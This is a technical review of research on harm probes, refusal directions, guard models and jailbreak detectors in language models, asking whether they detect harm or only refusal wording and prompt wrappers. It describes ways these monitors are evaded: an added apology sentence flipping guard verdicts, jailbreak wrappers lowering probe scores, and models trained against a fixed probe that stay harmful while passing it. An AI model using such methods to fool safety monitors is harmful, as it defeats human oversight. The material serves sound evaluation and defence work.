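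The labels may also differ from the model's own judgement of harm. Llama-3 refused a prompt asking how to "strangle options" to make money, which a person can see is harmless but the model may have misread. If so, its refusal followed from its judgement, and the prompt doesn't separate the two. The score at the end of the user's text suggests that the model had not misread such prompts, but the model does more computation between that token and the last marker. The two positions might therefore hold an earlier and a later judgement of harm, instead of a judgement and a decision about whether to refuse. Zhao and colleagues could test this by asking the model whether each mismatched prompt is harmful and keeping only those where its answer matches the label.

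Refusal is hard to label. Zhao and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains one of a set of stock phrases. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same method and lists ten phrases, including "i'm sorry", "i cannot" and "advise against". This list would miss a reply that says only "That would be illegal", and would count "I can't recommend this recipe enough" as a refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* found such phrases less reliable for models that reason at length before answering. Mishra and colleagues found that phrase matching had counted some replies as answers when they hedged, gave a sanitised answer or refused in other words. Some "harmful, answered" prompts may therefore belong in the "harmful, refused" cell.

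People don't always agree on whether a response is a refusal. In Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two authors independently labelled 1,200 responses to jailbreaks. Their Cohen's kappa for refusal was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner comparison because it changes the model's behaviour while the prompts stay the same. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but the harm score at the end of the user's text hardly changed. Differences in wording or source can't explain this result, so it is good evidence that the score doesn't simply follow the model's refusals.

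The same experiment complicates Zhao and colleagues' account of the last marker. They subtracted the average of harmless prompts that the model answered from the average of harmful prompts that it also answered. $R$ is 0 in both groups, so the formula leaves only $a$. Yet adding this direction to harmless prompts caused high refusal rates. Either the last marker also carries harm, or it carries a tendency to refuse that no longer shows in the reply. Zhao and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the direction a refusal direction. They also cite a result by Siu and colleagues that fits their view better. That study computed a direction from the same marker by contrasting refused harmful prompts with refused harmless ones, so $R$ was 1 in both groups, and the direction was not effective at causing refusals.

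### Replications and failures in 2026

Mishra and colleagues re-tested the two positions on 15 models. To avoid relying on one dataset's mismatched prompts, they used prompts that one model refused and another answered, with 115 to 317 such prompts for every pair of models. Chang and colleagues show how much such disagreement can come from the model instead of the text. Refusal rates on individual jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.984 between copies of one pretrained model that differed only in the order of their later training examples, and 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data.

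For two models $A$ and $B$, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which $A$'s detector score separates the prompts $A$ refused from those it answered, using only prompts on which the models disagreed. Mishra and colleagues calculate

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

$B$ answered every prompt in this set that $A$ refused. If the two detectors agreed on each prompt's score, an AUROC of 0.7 for $A$ would mean 0.3 for $B$, and $\Pi$ would be zero. If each detector followed its own model's refusals, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.70, $\Pi$ would be 0.45. Mishra and colleagues obtained about this value from the probability that a model's reply begins with a refusal.

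They report that scores from the end of the user's text were largely independent of each model's own refusals, while scores from the last marker correlated with them. In a regression that controlled for the harm label and for how many other models refused, an increase of one standard deviation in Latent Guard's score at the end of the user's text multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.4. The factor was 1.9 for Llama Guard 3, which has no access to the model's hidden states, so the association that remains for Latent Guard is not evidence that it reads the model's decision.

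This supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction, but $\Pi$ could be positive at the last marker even if the detector reads harmfulness rather than refusal. One model might represent a request as harmful and refuse it while the other represents it as harmless and answers, so a detector that reads each model's representation of harmfulness would also track its refusals. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that $\Pi$ would not detect a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

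A detector can be independent of refusal and still detect harm poorly. On rewritten prompts, a TF-IDF classifier ranked prompts by harmfulness better than the original Latent Guard did in all 15 models. This comparison doesn't test whether such a detector catches more than the model's own refusals do.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a real example of the problem in the formula. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977 when both were taken at the end of the user's text. Reblitz-Richardson points out that this is nearly a tautology because the two contrasts overlap. The similarity was only 0.16 between that harmfulness direction and the refusal direction from a later token. Zhao and colleagues' low similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2 also compares directions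 from different tokens. Other things change between tokens too, so the low similarity can't show on its own that the directions differ because one represents harm and the other refusal.

How easily harmfulness and refusal can be separated also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues extracted the two directions from 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 ordinary conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and diverged only in late layers. Zhao and colleagues, who used a closely related Llama-3 model, found that steering worked best at layers 9 and 11. So the layers where these directions most influence the model may be close to those where harmfulness and refusal are hardest to separate.

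Chua and colleagues found that, at layer 27, successful role-play jailbreaks lowered the refusal score but not the harm score, while successful requests disguised as code lowered both. Successful jailbreaks that another model had reworded lowered the harm score but left the refusal score high, which shows that even the refusal direction is an imperfect guide to whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues had also found that persuasive rewording could turn the harm score negative, while the other jailbreaks mainly lowered the refusal score.

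Attempts to repeat the steering results have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson ran the reply-inversion test on two newer models. Adding the harm direction inverted 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result was not reproduced in a second test, which used added vectors of equal length and included random directions. In that test, the harm direction inverted no replies and moved them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model alone.

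In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to remove refusal before measuring harm. They switched off the attention heads (parts of the attention step) that contribute most to refusal, then trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts. In the formula, this makes $b$ zero instead of balancing $R$, although differences between the datasets remain. They then steered three models along the resulting direction on 100 ambiguous prompts and counted how often the model interpreted the prompt in a harmful sense.

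| Model | Prompts given a harmful reading | Of these, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 90 |

Wu and colleagues claim that the harm direction changes the model's understanding of a prompt without triggering refusal. This claim fits only the results for Llama, which mostly produced negative content with a warning. In the other two models, nearly all the harmful readings were refusals. Since the count treats a refusal as a harmful reading, a direction that only caused refusals would have scored just as well. The results for Mistral and Qwen therefore don't demonstrate a separate representation of harm, though they are consistent with one, because recognising harm should normally lead to refusal.

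### What steering and removal can establish

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the hidden state, while removal deletes whatever component the state has along $v$. If $v$ has length 1, the two operations are

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Steering tests whether a direction can change the model's behaviour. Strong steering may do this even if the model seldom uses the direction, so random directions of equal length are an important control. Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If the model still refuses, it was probably using something else, although later layers may have rebuilt the removed information.

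Adding a direction or deleting it does not separate a mixture into its parts. In the example with $d = a + 0.96\,b$, adding $d$ increases both refusal and harm. If the vectors are equally long, deleting the component along $d$ from a refused harmful prompt removes almost all of both. A direction can pass both tests as a "refusal direction" even though about half of it represents harm.

Checking what else changes after a removal is more informative. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from two models and measured their accuracy at judging whether actions were right or wrong. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy barely moved, from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, far more than after the removal of random directions. The refusal direction seems to be separable from moral judgement in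 the first model but not in the second. (Moral judgement is related to recognising harmful requests, but it isn't the same task.)

Another intervention copies part of a hidden state from one prompt to another. Reblitz-Richardson did this in OLMo-3 with 42 matched pairs of requests to see which differences between them drive refusal. Copying only the component along a harm direction reproduced about a third of the full effect on refusal. Copying the components along 16 moral directions reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal but 66% of the effect on moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow harm signal. But the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap between refusal and judgement included zero, and in Llama-3.1-8B refusal depended on a much broader range of moral content.

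One researcher has proposed requiring a removal test before anyone relies on a probe's direction. In experiments on four model families, most of the directions detected refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) well, and steering along them changed the behaviour, but removing them did not always reduce it. In Gemma-2, removing the difference between the class averages for refusal slightly increased refusals, while removing a direction from logistic regression reduced them. The researcher suggests that the difference of averages had picked up a confound, such as sentence length or register, that also varied a great deal within each class. He or she recommends deleting the largest source of variation within the classes before subtracting the averages, and using the corrected direction if it differs from the original by more than a set cut-off. The proposal has not been replicated,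 and the cut-off was chosen using the same experiments.

A direction that passes this test may still be a poor detector of harm. Removing the direction shows whether the model's behavior relies on it, but the detector's errors depend on which prompts score highly along it. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, a direction it uses for refusal will flag that harmless question too.

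## Detectors of harmful responses and the wording of refusals

Refusal also confounds detectors of harmful responses. Although it correlates with harm among prompts, it correlates with safety among responses to harmful prompts, because a response that only declines gives no harmful help. A response detector that relies on refusal will therefore classify harmful text as safe when the text contains an apology.

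The confound is also easier to learn here. Zhao and colleagues found traces of refusal in the hidden states before the model had written a word, but in a finished response the refusal is in the text itself, usually in one of a few stock phrases. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often collect harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without it. This strengthens the link between refusal wording and the harmless label, and the two classes also differ in which model wrote them.

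### Refusals in the training data

Feng and colleagues counted refusals in WildGuardMix and GR-Train, two datasets for training guard models. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
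| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A classifier that labeled every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would be right on 89% of responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. In WildGuardMix, it would catch every harmful response and mislabel only the 2,294 harmless responses that aren't refusals.

These are counts of responses labelled as refusals, but Feng and colleagues treat them as counts of refusal expressions. A response can contain a refusal expression without being labelled a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), for example, counts a disclaimer followed by the requested harmful content as compliance. If WildGuardMix's annotators followed a similar rule, the zero in the table is partly a result of how they defined refusal, and some of the 8,341 harmful responses may contain an apology.

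Labels from automatic judges can add to the problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges of which text source was safer, and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Panels of judges reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

A third dataset, Aegis2, has more varied safe responses. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic ones that refuse directly, offer other kinds of help, explain the possible harm or steer the conversation elsewhere. Feng and colleagues do not report how many refusals Aegis2 contains.

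### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

To test whether guard models rely on refusal wording, Feng and colleagues added one sentence to the start of each of 282 harmful responses from WildGuardMix's test set and changed nothing else. Three of the added sentences were refusals: one plain, one with an apology and one with a friendly greeting. The three controls were a sentence that introduces the requested information, a remark about safety and an unrelated fact.

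They call their measure the detection failure rate:

$$\mathrm{DFR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \max_{p}\ I_p(x),$$

where $D$ is the set of harmful responses, and $I_p(x)$ is 1 if adding sentence $p$ to response $x$ changes the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. A response counts as a failure if any of the three refusals reverses the verdict. The rate for the controls works the same way.

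| Guard model | Training data | Refusal added | Control added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Not disclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | Not disclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Not disclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Not disclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
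| Nemotron Safety Guard-8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning-4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard-7B originally caught only 67% of the harmful responses, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The sentence with an apology reversed all of these verdicts on its own, and the other two sentences reversed no others. The controls show that not every new opening sentence has this effect.

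For the two Aegis2 guards, a refusal had little more effect than a control sentence. Feng and colleagues fairly describe this ordering as consistent with their audit, but the guards also differ in size, underlying model and training method. Training one copy of a model on WildGuardMix and another on Aegis2 would isolate the effect of the data.

Aegis2's extra safe responses without refusals may help because they make the absence of a refusal a poor sign of harm, so a guard has to learn something about content to classify them. But however many such responses a dataset contains, a refusal remains a perfect sign of safety if no harmful response includes one. Adding harmful responses that contain refusals would break that link directly.

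The effect also occurs when the refusal comes later in the response. On the Aegis2 test set, WildGuard-7B's failure rate was 55% with the refusal at the start, 56% in the middle and 59% at the end. Llama Guard 3-1B's rate was 8% with the refusal at the start and 39% at the end. Feng and colleagues report controls only for sentences at the start of WildGuardMix responses, so some of that 39% could come from adding any sentence at the end.

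### Meaning or familiar phrasing

Feng and colleagues also tested parts of the refusals, alone and in combination, on WildGuard-7B. Adding a bare statement of inability reversed the verdict on 4.6% of the harmful responses, and adding the full sentence reversed 21.4%. An apology alone reversed 7.1%, and an apology with a full refusal reversed 37.7%. The closing words of the refusal sentence, which don't express a refusal on their own, reversed none. They conclude that the shortcut grows stronger as the added text expresses a more complete refusal.

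Familiarity could explain the same pattern. Feng and colleagues took their main refusals from the most common ones in WildGuardMix's training data, so each added piece also brings the text closer to a phrase that appeared many times in the guard's training. Two other complete refusals, one that opens by describing the assistant and one that declines to give information on the topic, reversed only 15% and 7%. The second reversed no more than the bare apology, although its meaning is as clear as that of the full sentences. But on GuardReasoner-1B, these two were the most effective of the six refusals tested, so familiar phrasing can't fully explain the pattern for every guard.

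Five of the guards give a separate verdict on whether the response is a refusal. If an added sentence changed the harm verdict only by making the guard mistake the response for a refusal, the refusal verdict should change too. When a sentence changed WildGuard-7B's harm verdict to harmless, it also changed the refusal verdict in 62% of cases. The figures were 66% and 42% for the small and large GuardReasoner models, and 35% and 19% for the two Qwen3Guard models. Refusal wording therefore often changes the harm verdict without changing the refusal verdict, and a developer can't catch these failures by looking for responses that the guard newly labels as refusals.

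### Removing the shortcut from a guard model

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. They froze each guard's weights and attached an on-off switch to every attention head and MLP neuron. They trained the switches so that the parts left on reproduced the guard's normal verdicts, and the parts turned off reproduced its mistaken ones when run instead. A penalty kept the number of parts turned off small, and they then deleted those parts. For most guards, they trained the switches on 300 harmful responses whose verdict a refusal had reversed, 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant responses.

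Across seven guards (excluding the two Aegis2 guards), the average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. F1 on unmodified responses fell only slightly, from 75.3% to 75.0%. The switches were trained only on refusals at the start of responses, but the repair also worked on refusals in the middle and at the end, and on BeaverTails, a dataset not used in training. It worked least well on GuardReasoner-1B, whose failure rate fell from 21.7% to 11.7%.

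The failure rate needs to be read alongside the guard's other scores, because a guard that catches no harmful responses has no correct verdicts to lose. When Feng and colleagues deleted only neurons from WildGuard-7B, its failure rate dropped to zero, but it also caught only 30% of harmful responses, down from 67%. A guard can also lower its failure rate by flagging more of everything. The repaired Llama Guard 3-1B caught 77% of harmful responses instead of 64%, but judging by its F1 and recall, the share of its flags that were correct fell from about 70% to 56%. WildGuard-7B's main repair is more convincing because its failure rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, while the share of correct flags fell only from about 87% to 81%.

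The repaired guards could still recognise genuine refusals, with F1 on that task changing by at most 2.11 points. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that relying on refusal wording to judge harm is partly separate from recognising a refusal. However, they tested the repair with the same three refusals they had used to train it, so it may not work on new wording.

### What probes on responses have shown

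All nine detectors in this test are fine-tuned guard models, not probes on a frozen model. Training a probe on WildGuardMix would likewise reward it for relying on refusal, but the probe could be more or less vulnerable than a guard.

No published study appears to have run the refusal-sentence test on a probe. The result would probably depend on which tokens the probe reads. Suppose a probe flags any response whose average token score is above zero, and a harmful response of 200 tokens averages 2. A refusal of ten tokens, each scoring −8, is then added at the end. Later tokens can't change the hidden states of earlier ones, so the first 200 scores stay the same. The new average is (200 × 2 − 10 × 8)/210, or about 1.5, and the probe still flags the response. A probe that reads only the last token would score the response −8 and not flag it. A refusal at the start could change every hidden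 state after it, so its effect is harder to predict.

Of the three datasets that Khatri and colleagues used, only BeaverTails tests for harmful responses. Their probe reached an F1 of 82.7% on it (and 83.5% on the prompts of AEGIS 2.0), but the BeaverTails figure is hard to interpret because they describe running prompts through the model without saying whether a prompt includes the answer. Some BeaverTails questions have both a harmful and a harmless answer, and a probe that read only the question would give both answers the same score. Khatri and colleagues don't report results separately for refusals and other safe answers, so readers can learn little from the F1 about whether the probe relies on refusal.

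The detector in Xu's *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* reads responses. Xu attached a machine-optimised string to each of 800 harmful prompts, collected Llama-3.2-1B's answers, and averaged the hidden states of the first eight tokens of each answer. The detector compares this average with its five nearest neighbours among refused training examples and its five nearest among accepted ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.960 on held-out answers at the layer where the training classes were furthest apart.

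The labels in this experiment depend partly on refusal language. An answer counted as refused if it contained refusal language and Llama Guard didn't flag it, and as accepted if it contained no refusal language and Llama Guard flagged it. Xu dropped answers on which the two checks conflicted, which are the ones that could separate harm from refusal wording.

The detector also reads only the first eight tokens of the answer. In the training data of *Kelp* (2025), which describes a detector that works while the model is writing, only 1.25% of samples had a harmful token among the first ten. Xu chose the attack strings to make the model begin with an agreeable word such as "Sure". The first eight tokens should therefore show whether the model has agreed to help, but seldom contain the harmful content. A text classifier trained on the same eight tokens would show how much the hidden states add.

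The test set also had only 14 accepted answers, along with 226 refusals. Xu's accuracy of 0.883 and F1 of 0.481 imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 but also flagged 27 refusals, so only about a third of its flags were correct. This is why the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct flags over all thresholds, was only 0.587, although guessing would give about 0.06.

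*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) comes closer to a crossed design. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in a masked response over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. It groups a response classifier's scores by whether the request was harmful and how the model eventually responded. But its main tests use hidden states from before any token of the response is final, so they test prediction of the response and can't show how a written refusal affects the score. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, also reported a probe on the first generated tokens, but has since withdrawn support for the results because of errors in the evaluation code.

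### What models learn when trained against a probe

Training a model to lower a probe's score can also show what the probe responds to. If refusal wording is the main thing that lowers the score, the model should learn to refuse. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models this way to make them safer.

The researchers started from two models that answer harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never had training to refuse. They fitted a probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless BeaverTails answers, giving every token the label of its whole answer. They then had the model answer new requests and adjusted it to reduce the loss

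$$\max(0,\ 1 + z_t),$$

averaged over the tokens, where $z_t$ is the probe's score for token $t$ and scores above zero mean harmful. The loss reaches zero once every token scores −1 or less. A second term limited changes to the model's answers to ordinary requests.

With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero but the answers stayed harmful. Training had shifted the hidden states of harmful and harmless answers together until the harmful ones crossed to the harmless side of the probe's threshold, though the two classes remained separable. When the researchers refitted the probe after every adjustment, harmful answers became much rarer.

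On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, explicit refusals still made up at most 1% of responses in the selected versions. Some responses redirected the request. One answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish. Others appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, such as a hacking program with a comment where the code should be. Many, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text that repeated itself or trailed off.

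The abstract of *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes models that reinterpret harmful prompts or change the subject "rather than producing explicit refusals", although the title seems to suggest the opposite. The methods are so similar that this looks like an earlier account of the same project, so it doesn't count as an independent replication.

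These results are some evidence against the idea that the probes detect only refusal wording, because training lowered the score in other ways. Removing the refusal direction again after training also changed the models' harmfulness scores by only −0.03 to +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas it raised the ordinary Llama 3's score from 0.09 to 0.76. But neither model was likely to refuse before training, and the penalty on ordinary requests may have discouraged large changes in style. A model that already refused some harmful requests would be a better test, since training could easily make it refuse more.

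The probes may also have responded to vocabulary. In one example, the trained model answered a harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe. A newly fitted probe rated the recipe harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", which referred to a dessert. The high score is therefore a false alarm at that token, and it could come from the word itself or from the harmful request earlier in the context. The paper instead takes it to show that the harmful concept is still detectable.

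The newly fitted probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on BeaverTails answers, about the same as before training (0.88 and 0.89). The paper doesn't report these scores separately for refusals and other answers. For a further test, it labels model answers with two automatic judges, one of them WildGuard. If a guard relies on refusal wording, that can bias a probe's labels, although few labels can be affected when the models seldom refuse.

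### A test set for response detectors

Four kinds of response would distinguish a detector of harm from the most likely alternatives. The table shows how an idealised version of each detector would classify them.

| Response | Detects harmful content | Treats refusal as safe and all else as harmful | Treats refusal as a sign of harm | Detects a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content with a refusal sentence | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |
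| Harmless request, answered | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Harmful request, redirected safely without an apology | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Harmless request, refused | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass |

A detector trained on responses could learn to treat refusals as safe, while one trained on prompts and then applied to responses could learn to treat them as harmful. Only the refused harmless requests distinguish this second kind from a detector of harm. Only the safe redirections reveal a detector that responds to harmful requests rather than harmful responses. Such a detector would score well on any dataset where harmful prompts seldom get safe answers. The harmless answers should include step-by-step instructions, because harmful responses are often written as tutorials and a detector could learn that style instead.

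A test that adds refusals to harmful responses needs two controls, the original response and the same response with a neutral sentence added instead. Without the original, a harmful response that the probe never caught would look like a failure caused by the refusal. The refusals should vary in wording and position, and at least some should come from real cases where a model declined and then complied.

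Each response needs one label for its content and another for its wording. The policy behind *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard for model responses, is suitable for labeling content. It treats refusals and redirections as safe, and a response that refuses and then gives harmful help as unsafe. A single label for refusal or compliance isn't enough, because under the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, an answer that stays on a harmful topic but leaves out the usable details counts as a refusal even if it never declines, so it would get the same label as an apology.

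Every model that contributes to the set should supply responses of all four kinds. Otherwise, a probe could separate the four kinds by the style of the models that wrote them, much as prompt probes can rely on differences between source datasets.

The most informative test compares a harmful answer that contains a refusal sentence with a safe redirection that doesn't, both written in response to the same harmful request. A detector of harm gives the harmful answer a higher harm score than the redirection, while a detector that treats refusal wording as a sign of safety gives it a lower one. Repeating the comparison without the refusal sentence shows how much that wording alone changes the ranking.

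## Whether jailbreak detectors recognise the request or its wrapper

Test sets for jailbreak detectors usually combine wrapped harmful requests with plain harmless ones, so a detector that flags any unusual framing can classify every prompt correctly.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, show how much a detector's score can depend on how prompts are encoded. They encoded prompts in three ways that change the characters but not the content. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, while a simple statistic on the mix of characters, which uses no language model, reached at least 0.997. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

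The detector may fall to chance because the model can't read the encoded text. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in Luo and colleagues' experiments, can't decode one of these encodings at all. But if the model can't read the text, the detector's high score on the one-sided test must have come from the encoding.

A complete test set includes harmful and harmless requests, each with and without a wrapper, and uses the same wrappers for both kinds of request. The table shows how four idealised detectors would respond.

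| Prompt | Detects harm | Detects wrappers | Detects harm or wrappers | Detects only plainly stated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Harmful, wrapped | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Harmless, plain | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Harmless, wrapped | Pass | Flag | Flag | Pass |

Adding plain harmful prompts to the usual test shows whether a detector responds only to the wrapper. A detector that flags any prompt that is harmful or wrapped would still get a perfect score, and only wrapped harmless prompts can identify it. The probe from Mishra and colleagues flagged 59% of wrapped harmless prompts, so it behaves partly like such a detector. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) applies a similar control to prompt injections by comparing each attack with a clean twin. In new applications, probes on the earliest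 layers were the worst at ranking the attack above its twin.

### Wrapped requests that probes miss

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested probes on three of the four kinds of prompt. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, in which a probe on the prompt's last token determines whether the system activates a component that makes the model refuse. Their training data contained only plain harmful and harmless prompts. The test prompts were held-out requests from SORRY-Bench, the same requests inside jailbreak templates, and XSTest's harmless prompts.

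| Share flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Harmful, wrapped | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless, plain (XSTest) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Since the requests are the same, the wrapper must cause the lower recall. The probes caught over 99% of AdvBench, so they don't fail on every new source of harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but would also flag more of XSTest, where the false-positive rate is already high.

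An attack designed to evade a detector can have a much larger effect. The mid-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* scored attacked prompts 66.4 points lower on average than their plain versions, and even the highest-scoring attacked prompt fell below the threshold. Without wrapped harmless prompts, it's impossible to tell whether the probe stopped ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones or whether the attack would have lowered harmless scores just as much.

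Compressing the hidden state less did not consistently improve Doda's probes. They first reduce it to 64 numbers, which might discard the information needed to detect wrapped requests. Keeping 1,024 numbers instead raised recall on jailbreaks only from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama, barely changed it for Mistral, and lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo.

To find out what the probes miss, Doda measured how much of a given direction $d$ survives the compression:

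$$E_W(d) = \frac{\lVert \Pi_W d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2},$$

where $\Pi_W$ keeps only the part of $d$ that can affect the probe. In Llama, the difference between the averages of harmful and harmless training prompts scored 9.0%. The difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts scored only 3.5%. For comparison, a random direction in Llama's 4,096-number hidden state would score about 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The probe is therefore less sensitive to what distinguishes missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts, though not completely blind to it.

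Doda takes this as a sign that the probes rely on a shortcut, catching a jailbreak only when its hidden state still resembles that of a plain harmful request. But the result is partly built into the comparison. By definition, the probe scores missed jailbreaks as harmless, so it can't be very sensitive to what sets them apart. The difference also includes the wrapper, which a good harm detector should ignore. Subtracting the average of harmless requests in the same wrappers would remove the wrapper's contribution.

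### Evidence at earlier tokens

The probes may detect the harmful request while the model is reading it, even if the score is low by the end of the prompt. Doda looked for the original request inside each missed jailbreak and found it in 87 of 250 cases for Llama, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo. In all of these cases, the probe's highest score within the request was above the threshold. For Llama, that highest score averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

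Taking the maximum score over all tokens flagged every XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak. One reason is that each token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token of a harmless prompt had an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 20-token prompt would be flagged 88% of the time. The probes were also not trained on hidden states from the middle of a prompt, so their scores there may mean little. A marker in the chat template that always scored above the threshold would also flag every prompt.

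On Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998, so a high maximum within a located harmful request doesn't show that the probe detected harm there. Running the same test on harmless requests in the same templates would show whether they score lower.

Doda's alternative uses the whole sequence of hidden states. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain values. Doda reduced each token's hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted one such model to harmful training prompts and another to harmless ones. Let $P_1$ be the probability that the harmful model gives to a prompt's whole sequence, and $P_0$ the probability that the harmless model gives to it. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the score is

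$$\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{P_1}{P_0}.$$

A positive score means the harmful model fits the sequence better. This method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks the Llama probe missed, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo. It flagged fewer XSTest prompts than the probes (9.5%, 15.0% and 6.0%), so it didn't gain recall simply by flagging more prompts of every kind.

Doda's method may still be detecting wrappers. Neither of its two models was fitted to wrapped prompts, and the one for harmful prompts might fit long, elaborate text better whatever the request. Longer XSTest prompts tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. Latent Guard's results on jailbreaks also don't show whether it detects the request or the wrapper, because Zhao and colleagues wrapped only harmful requests.

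### A paired test of intent and success

Luo and colleagues tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, each both plain and inside one of five wrappers, such as a role-play or a research pretext. Llama-3.1-8B generated the responses, and Llama Guard 3 classified them as harmful or not.

The paper's main detector, Active Attention Probing, reads attention instead of hidden states. A wrapper moves the request within the prompt, so a detector that reads attention at the request would measure at a different position. Active Attention Probing avoids this by inserting three trained vectors at a fixed place in the system prompt and measuring how strongly the last token attends to them. A classifier trained on plain BeaverTails prompts turns these measurements into a harm score.

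Let $\mu_{hw}$ be the average score, where $h$ is 1 for harmful requests and $w$ is 1 for wrapped ones. The average effect of wrapping, and the difference between its effects on harmful and harmless requests, are

$$\tau_W = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_{01}-\mu_{00}) + (\mu_{11}-\mu_{10})\right], \qquad \tau_{HW} = (\mu_{11}-\mu_{10}) - (\mu_{01}-\mu_{00}).$$

Luo and colleagues report that wrapping changed the detector's scores by −0.094 on average across harmful and harmless requests, and that the change for harmful requests was 0.257 lower than for harmless ones. Wrapping therefore lowered the scores of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised those of harmless ones by about 0.03. A detector that recognised the wrapper would have scored both kinds of request much higher when wrapped, so this detector does not recognise the wrapper and is closer to a detector of plainly stated harm.

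With wrapping, the AUROC for distinguishing harmful and harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803, while the share of harmful requests that produced harmful output rose from 5% to 27%. Of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 attacks succeeded and 73 failed. When each success was paired with each failure, the failed attack had the higher score in 78% of pairs, so the AUROC for ranking successes above failures was only 0.220.

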